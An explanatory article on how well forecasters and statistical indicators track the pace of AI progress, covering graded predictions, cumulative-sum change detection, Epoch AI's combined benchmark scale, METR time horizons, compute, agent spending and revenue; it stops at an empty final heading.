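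Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so rapid gains must eventually slow, and forecasters can also err by expecting them to continue. Epoch AI's respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81 percent. Some had argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb.

### The wall of late 2024

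Forecasts that expected progress too soon are also easy to find, especially among well-known people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that had come due by September 2026. Four failed because they expected too much too soon, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd judges more broadly that AI executives were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

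In late 2024, many commentators made the opposite mistake, concluding from news reports that AI had hit a wall. In November, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, had leveled off.

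The reports were probably right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that no leading company had yet completed a substantially larger training run, though they were very unsure.

The wider conclusion that progress had hit a wall was wrong. Two months before the reports, the preview of o1 had already pointed to another source of progress. In December, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 percent to about 24 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later estimated that progress had sped up seven months before the reports.

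The source of progress had changed, but many readers took the reports to mean that progress was slowing. A laboratory could reasonably have responded by moving computing power from pre-training to reasoning models. Delaying its safeguards would have been an overreaction, since nothing in the reports showed that models as a whole would improve more slowly.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming and research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many of its predictions are specific enough to grade.

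Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February 2026 that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would actually take about 18. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them.

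These estimates do not clearly show that actual progress was catching up with the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out several older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, when the score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5 percent instead of the predicted 85. The averaging method matters as much, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories in the February grading would already have given 75 percent.

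The individual results were also mixed. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction for 2025, while its valuation lagged. Coding time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as the authors' model had implied, but their published graph contained an error, and actual growth was only two-thirds as fast as the graph showed. AI's help with research fell short of the prediction, partly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much it had been helping at the start.

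The authors were less accurate about politics and public opinion. They expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and their largest miss was on how much public attention AI would get. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, where most of the technical predictions held up but most of the political ones did not. Extending a trend line works less well for politics, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is a weak reason to trust someone's forecast of how governments will react.

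### Corrections in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published dated estimates for years, so outsiders can follow their corrections unusually closely. The table shows the date by which each thought there was a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have arrived, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Estimates made up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April.

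| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo lengthened the estimate in 2025 because events were moving more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to their model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Neither thought progress had fallen below its historical pace. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be even faster, with horizons reaching eight hours by August, but that had not happened.

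A planner who had assumed the historical pace should therefore have shortened their timelines in the same months that Kokotajlo and Lifland were lengthening theirs. Newspapers made this harder to see by comparing the scenario's date of 2027, which its authors considered the most likely year, with later medians. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, so the comparison exaggerated the change.

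The reversal in April 2026 rested mostly on measurements. METR had revised its test, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. The earlier figure is exactly halfway between seven months and four, although they do not say they reached it by averaging. Greenblatt had published the figure of 135 days, or about four and a half months, more than seven months before the reversal. But it covered only part of a year, so waiting for more models was defensible.

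Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, a change that depended more on judgment. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, so on a simple extrapolation it could account for about a third of the 18-month shift in Kokotajlo's date for that milestone. The distinction between the two kinds of change matters because new measurements can quickly test a doubling time, but nobody can test the required horizon until an AI replaces the programmers.

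The group made a larger correction in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. They all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

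A forecaster whose model gave so little probability to what happened should change the model. It is less clear by how much, because a single report prompted most of the revision, and a value at the low end of METR's range would have been much less surprising. The group could not determine why its model had failed, and it published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent. Several other prominent people shortened their timelines after the same report (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*), so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

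Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were revising their forecasts too quickly, after at first largely endorsing METR's findings. More computing power for experiments may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's estimate also covers the automation of AI research, not whether automated researchers could soon produce AI that beats experts in every other field, where useful data may be harder to collect. A planner who accepts this objection can still act on the report by bringing forward the date for automated AI research while keeping a wide range for what follows.

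## How quickly could a change of pace be seen in the data?

In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. A run of strong models can be luck, so anyone watching the data has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Engineers who monitor factories and power grids have the same problem, and statisticians have worked out how fast a test can detect a change for a given rate of false alarms. Their results help in judging whether people were slow to notice that AI progress had sped up.

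### Fast detection and false alarms

A more sensitive test detects a change sooner but also raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. The random variation is ten times the size of the rise, which makes the change too small to see on a graph. With an alarm threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 observations after it happened, or two months if the data arrive daily. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

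They used the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It compares two hypotheses, here an old pace of progress and a new one. For each new observation x, the analyst calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = ln(probability of x at the new pace / probability of x at the old pace)

This number is positive when the observation fits the new pace better and negative when it fits the old pace better. The analyst adds it to a running total, W, and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative:

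new W = max(0, old W + ℓ(x))

When W reaches a chosen threshold, h, the analyst raises an alarm. Without the reset, years of progress at the old pace would build up a large negative total, which new evidence would have to cancel before W could reach h.

A simpler test uses only the latest observation, so it is poor at detecting small but lasting changes. People who judge the pace of AI by the newest record score are in effect using this test.

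Two approximations describe how the cumulative-sum test performs:

average delay ≈ h / I

average time between false alarms ≥ e^h

I is the information per observation, the average value of ℓ(x) once the new pace has begun. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to language models' errors, explains the first formula intuitively. Each observation adds I to the total on average, so the total takes about h / I observations to reach h. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states the second formula and notes that the delay grows as the two hypotheses become more alike. According to Xie and colleagues, no other test can have a much shorter delay when false alarms have to be rare.

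### A worked example

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measures models' ability on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It estimates that the best score rose by 0.352 units a year (0.029 a month) before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year (0.057 a month) afterward.

Assume that each month's gain varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 0.03 units. This noise figure is only illustrative, not an estimate from real data. For normally distributed noise,

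I = (difference in monthly gain)² / (2 × noise²) = 0.0281² / (2 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.44

If the analyst wants false alarms to be at least 24 months apart on average, h is ln 24, or about 3.18. The average delay is then 3.18 / 0.44, or about 7 months.

With these numbers, the monthly calculation is ℓ(x) = 31.2 × (x − 0.0434), where 0.0434 is halfway between the two monthly gains. The table shows an invented run in which the new pace begins in month 4.

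| Month | Gain | ℓ(x) | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 1.45 | 3.12 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 3.32 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fourth month of the new pace, faster than average because the gains in those months happened to be large.

The noise matters more than the choice of threshold, as the average delays in the next table show.

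| Minimum average time between false alarms | Delay in months, noise 0.015 | Delay in months, noise 0.03 | Delay in months, noise 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 5.7 | 23 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 7.3 | 29 |
| 10 years | 2.7 | 10.9 | 44 |

Doubling the noise from 0.03 to 0.06 quadruples the delay, from about 7 months to about 29. At the original noise level, making false alarms five times rarer adds less than four months. An organization that wants earlier warning therefore gains more from better measurement than from a lower threshold. The bound on false alarms is also conservative, since a more exact calculation for the 7-month case puts false alarms more than ten years apart.

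The test requires the analyst to choose the new pace in advance, which is a weakness that matters for AI. A test built to detect 0.689 units a year gains no evidence on average if the true pace is 0.52, halfway between the old pace and 0.689, even though that is almost 50 percent faster than before. A planner should therefore test for the smallest change in pace that would upset the plan.

### Combining benchmarks on one scale

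A test like this needs a long series of comparable scores, and single benchmarks rarely provide one. Easy benchmarks saturate, and hard ones give every early model a score near zero. The researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* got around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 2, GPT-4 would score about 27 percent and GPT-5 about 75 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models whose scores link their benchmarks.

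The fit uses no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. But the fit reduces each model's ability to a single number. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse on one that involves images. A period when developers concentrated on coding could therefore look like general progress if the collection of benchmarks contained many coding tests.

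Developers could also create an apparent acceleration by tuning models to well-known benchmarks. To check for this, the researchers compared benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with the rest. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two months of progress at the new pace, and a difference that size could easily be chance. This is some reassurance, but the check didn't test whether the difference grew over time, and tuning that increased over time would affect the pace.

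### Detection in simulations

The researchers then tested whether their method could detect an acceleration. They generated artificial histories in which ability grew at a steady rate and then faster. One typical setup had 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of them. The researchers fitted a line with one bend to the best models and counted an acceleration as detected if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

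The method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to detect. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

The cumulative-sum example is much more sensitive to noise than the simulations because it assumes that a lucky month raises the level of ability permanently. In the simulations, random errors affect each model's score separately and do not build up, while the gap between the old and new trends keeps widening. A rough calculation for the simulations has the delay growing with the noise to the power of two-thirds, so eight times the noise would make the delay about four times as long. Real data probably contain both kinds of noise, since some models are badly measured and some advances are sudden jumps in ability. The 29-month figure is therefore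 close to a worst case for that level of noise.

The simulated test was fast, but it produced many false alarms. When the researchers generated histories with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. At the average rate, if a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has sped up, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 40 percent, even if the test always catches a real acceleration. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for investigation and combining it with other evidence.

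The cumulative-sum test can be just as fast if it is also allowed frequent false alarms. Lowering its alarm threshold, h, to about 1.1 cuts the average delay from 7 months to 2.5, but guarantees an average of only three months between false alarms.

### The change of pace in 2024

On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just under the researchers' twofold threshold, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. But estimates scatter around the true value, so the estimate for a real doubling would fall below that threshold about half the time.

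Epoch AI repeated the analysis with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same measure, using models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It also fitted trends to METR's time horizons.

| Data | Estimated change | Pace afterward, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmarks, models since 2023 | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Combined benchmarks, older models included | Mid-2024 | About 1.7 |
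| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 8, 2024 | 1.85 |
| METR time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 |

The four estimates agree that progress sped up, but they are not independent, since they cover many of the same models. The April date is also uncertain. When Epoch AI reran its analysis on random resamples of the data, 90 percent of the estimated dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90 percent of the estimated speed-ups fell between 1.3 and 3.1. A line with a bend fit better than a straight line in 80 to 90 percent of the resamples, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, which would have no single date of change. It also cautions that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

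The April date is puzzling because it falls five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Part of the explanation may be that Epoch AI's line can change slope but can't jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain as well as a faster pace, the line has to steepen early to reach the new level in time. At Epoch AI's slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 index points a year, a one-time gain of about 3 points in September 2024 would be enough to move the estimated change back to April. But reasoning models don't account for all of the early progress, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 in the index, already scored 4 points above the previous best.

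A test for slower progress on the index could easily have raised an alarm in early 2024, just weeks before the estimated acceleration. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next model in the index to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.6 in February 2024. At the pace Epoch AI estimates for that period, the best score should have risen by about 8 points. GPT-4's score has a wide margin of error, though, so the apparent slowdown may have been mostly noise.

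### Why people took longer than the simulations

| Event | Months after April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Detection in simulations with moderate noise | 2–3 |
| Average detection in the cumulative-sum example | 7 |
| METR suggests that the trend may be faster, March 2025 | 11 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* publishes the estimated change, December 2025 | 20 |
| METR's revised test supports the faster trend, January 2026 | 21 |
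| Epoch AI compares four measures, April 2026 | 24 |

These delays depend on when the change began, which is uncertain. Across Epoch AI's range of dates, METR's suggestion came 7 to 24 months after the change. If the change instead began in October 2024, as the time horizons suggest, the delay was 5 months.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 19, 2025) reported that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data moved the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. In the accompanying paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote that the gap between recent models and the long-run trend was hard to distinguish from noise. Models from 2024 alone implied that task length was doubling about every three months, but the researchers considered this too unreliable to extrapolate. Their original sample contained only two models from 2023.

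Adding older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, made the estimate of the long-run trend steadier, but it also made the headline figure of seven months less sensitive to recent changes. An organization that copied only that figure into its plan would have missed the warning published alongside it.

In a later version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model would land as far above the long-run trend as o3 by chance only 0.6 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence if people check every new model for a surprise. With 12 frontier models, the chance that at least one would land that far above the trend is about 7 percent. The researchers had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

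Real detection was slow partly because few models set records. The index data contain 17 record-setting models in four years, about one every three months, and they arrived unevenly. By Epoch AI's scores, three models set records between early April and late May 2024, and then none did until September. Even a perfect test could not have shown anything new about the frontier from public data that summer.

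The tests also kept changing. More than half of the benchmarks listed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* came out after April 2024, so nobody could have run the same analysis that summer. METR revised its test in January 2026, and *METR have released time horizons 1.1* reports that the new version included extra tasks and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The revision alone made progress look 26 percent faster, a large correction given that the acceleration in the same measure was about 40 percent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add that going from 3 to 30 minutes on METR's test is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal growth in time horizons does not always mean equal progress.

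The published date of the change was estimated from data that did not exist when the change happened. Xie and colleagues distinguish detecting a change as data arrive from locating it afterward in a complete series. Epoch AI located the change afterward, using 20 months of later results that showed how steep the new trend was. In September 2024, five months after the estimated change, a straight line through the existing scores would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly. Not all 20 months should count as recognition delay, because the evidence was weak for much of that time.

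*METR time horizons now 10x year* calls METR's original suggestion of a faster trend "pretty speculative" because six data points drove it, but treats the January 2026 update as confirmation. Specialists still gave the old trend a lot of weight in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 5 hours and 20 minutes on the revised test in November 2025, and doubling every 131 days from there would have given about 45 hours. The researcher had put only a 20 percent chance on anything above roughly 40 hours. The next model in the series, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

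### Did everything speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the change two years after its estimated date, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for machine learning problems. The study predates the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this as it added more data. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with different ways of selecting models and filling the gaps between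 releases, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. For these, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

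Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a real change.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A software company can reasonably plan on the faster pace, but the data are much weaker evidence for a company whose plan depends on AI negotiating contracts or managing staff. That company would need results on its own kind of work from several years of models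 to know whether its assumption had broken.

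## Which indicators warn earliest, and where does each fail?

Benchmarks and time horizons measure finished models, so they usually change only after a developer has bought the chips and trained the model. Planners who want more notice have to look at earlier steps, and they can check test scores they doubt against later ones. The table lists the main indicators from cause to effect.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it moves | Who can see it |
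|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and computing power | What developers can afford to train and run | Months to years before a model | Analysts, from company accounts and chip sales |
| Performance during training | How fast a model's errors fall, and early tests of its abilities | Weeks to months before release | The developer |
| Benchmark scores | Success on a fixed set of tasks | At release or soon after | Everyone |
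| Time horizons | The difficulty of the tasks a model completes | Usually weeks after release | Everyone, once METR publishes |
| Use inside laboratories | How much work staff give to models | When staff get a new model, often before release | The developer |
| Commercial use | What customers pay for | Months after release | The seller, then investors |
| Effects in the world | Outcomes, such as software flaws found | Months after release or later | Everyone, though the cause is often unclear |

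### Computing power and capital

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Spending has grown faster at some companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

These figures measure developers' resources, but not how well they use them. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Counting known training runs also misses a lot of computing use, because most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI analyzed.

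RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates the robustness of six signals about when very capable AI will arrive. The table's last column compares these ratings with events from earlier sections.

| Signal | RAND's rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, but AI progress sped up in 2024 |
| Capital investment | High | Investment kept rising, but investors wrongly sold chip shares in January 2025 |
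| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Right over five years, but some leading forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 while time horizons were growing faster |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Gains from pre-training reportedly leveled off in late 2024, but reasoning models kept progress going |
| Specific dates | Low | Leading forecasters moved their dates by years within months |
| Economic forecasts | Low | Power planners probably overestimated data center demand |

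RAND's low ratings still look accurate. Its high ratings are easy to misread because they measure each signal's consistency and independence, not how accurately it predicts dates. Computing power has grown steadily, but that growth gave little warning of changes in the pace of AI progress. The 2023 surge in chip sales may have contributed to the faster progress of 2024, but progress stayed fast after the surge ended. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

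The signals are also less independent than their ratings suggest. AI companies raise capital largely to buy computing power, and many forecasters base their dates on trends in computing power and benchmarks.

### What developers see first

Developers test a model while they are still building it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence emerged on August 7 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI published this account on September 6, so most outsiders learned of the evidence a month after it emerged.

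Even insiders can misread training activity. In the week after the restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, and the total hardly changed. Anyone who tracked only the most advanced models would have seen a sharp slowdown.

Some outsiders get access to internal data by agreement, but they may not be able to share what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about released and unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers outside the company therefore can't check much of the assessment.

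### Benchmark scores

MMLU shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many later frontier models have clustered in the high 80s.

Tests can also be too hard to register early gains. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent on it and the next version, Opus 5, scored 30.2 percent. The jump could reflect a sudden gain in ability, or steady gains that had brought the model within the test's range.

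Scores can also rise for reasons other than ability. RAND's report cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test in training. In another case, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking but released a substantially different model.

Even an accurate benchmark score can overstate a model's usefulness. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. A firm that assumed every passing fix was usable would have overestimated the number of usable fixes by a factor of about two.

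### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR usually rates a task's difficulty by the geometric mean of skilled people's successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

probability of success = σ(β × log₂(H / t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale uses, t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. The next table shows the curve for a model with a two-hour horizon and an illustrative β of 0.6.

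| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86 percent |
| 30 minutes | 77 percent |
| 1 hour | 65 percent |
| 2 hours | 50 percent |
| 4 hours | 35 percent |
| 8 hours | 23 percent |

The same curve puts the horizon at 80 percent success at about 24 minutes, so a company that needs reliable work should plan around a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

The curve is an average over tasks, but a model's results on tasks of similar length can vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

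METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

### The 16-hour ceiling

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate was near the top of what METR's tasks could measure. The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an even wider interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours.

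The intervals are wide because METR has few very long tasks. If β is 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 65 percent of 8-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon should complete 77 percent. With ten such tasks, chance typically moves a model's score by about 14 percentage points, which is more than the 12-point difference between the models. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 55 independent tasks.

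Long tasks are expensive to add. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour. The cost would be higher because some attempts fail and someone has to design the tasks.

A test like this tends to reach its limit soonest when progress is fastest. Suppose a set of tasks can measure horizons from 2 to 16 hours, a range of three doublings, and a replacement takes 15 months to build. If horizons double every seven months, the test lasts 21 months and the replacement is ready in time. If they double every four months, the test lasts 12 months, which leaves three months with no reliable measurement. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, only about four months before Mythos Preview reached the ceiling.

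METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results in November and warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

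METR has also tried a cost-based measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI model and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure has no maximum score, but METR tested only models working alone and did not include the newest ones.

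Another new test, MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch AI, lets models work for weeks on rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best score by early July was 56 percent, so the test could still measure further progress.

### Spending on coding agents

According to RAND's report, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in AI ability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI reported on October 5, 2026, that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, measured at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

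By mid-August, according to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, agents had run for less total time than the human staff worked.

This growth cannot last long. After another year of monthly doubling, the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million a day. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the median stayed around $150 from June into July and then climbed steeply, and he guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). If so, internal spending was an early sign of a better model, but OpenAI published the chart too late for outsiders to benefit. Part of the jump could also reflect a higher price for the new model.

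### Spending, time saved and research progress

More spending on agents does not save time in proportion. If agents make half of a researcher's work ten times faster and do not help with the other half, the whole job takes 55 percent as long as before, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Spending more on the automated half cannot raise the speedup above 2 times.

Also, working faster doesn't always increase the value of the work by the same amount. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that the project doesn't need. Even the lower numbers may be inflated, since developers in an earlier METR study overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage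 points.

Controlled trials avoid this reliance on opinion, but a fair comparison group becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful, a problem similar to the ceiling on time horizons. METR (2026) found that in early 2025 AI made experienced developers' tasks take 19 percent longer. In a later trial, returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. Some developers would no longer work without AI, so the trial missed people and tasks for which the benefit may have been much larger.

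Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that this plausibly makes an individual researcher more than twice as productive, though AI-written code may be longer or less useful. Research progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and Kwa guessed that it would double only when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive.

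If computing power stays fixed and progress is proportional to researcher productivity raised to the power a, that guess implies a = ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.55. Doubling productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.5.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. Its agents still did very little high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so better agents were not the only possible cause.

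### Revenue

Revenue usually changes only after a model is released, because customers pay only for models they can use, but it shows whether they value what the benchmarks measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When Todd wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

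Total revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. Suppose one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A planner should check each company's growth before concluding that demand has sped up.

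### Software flaws and mathematics papers

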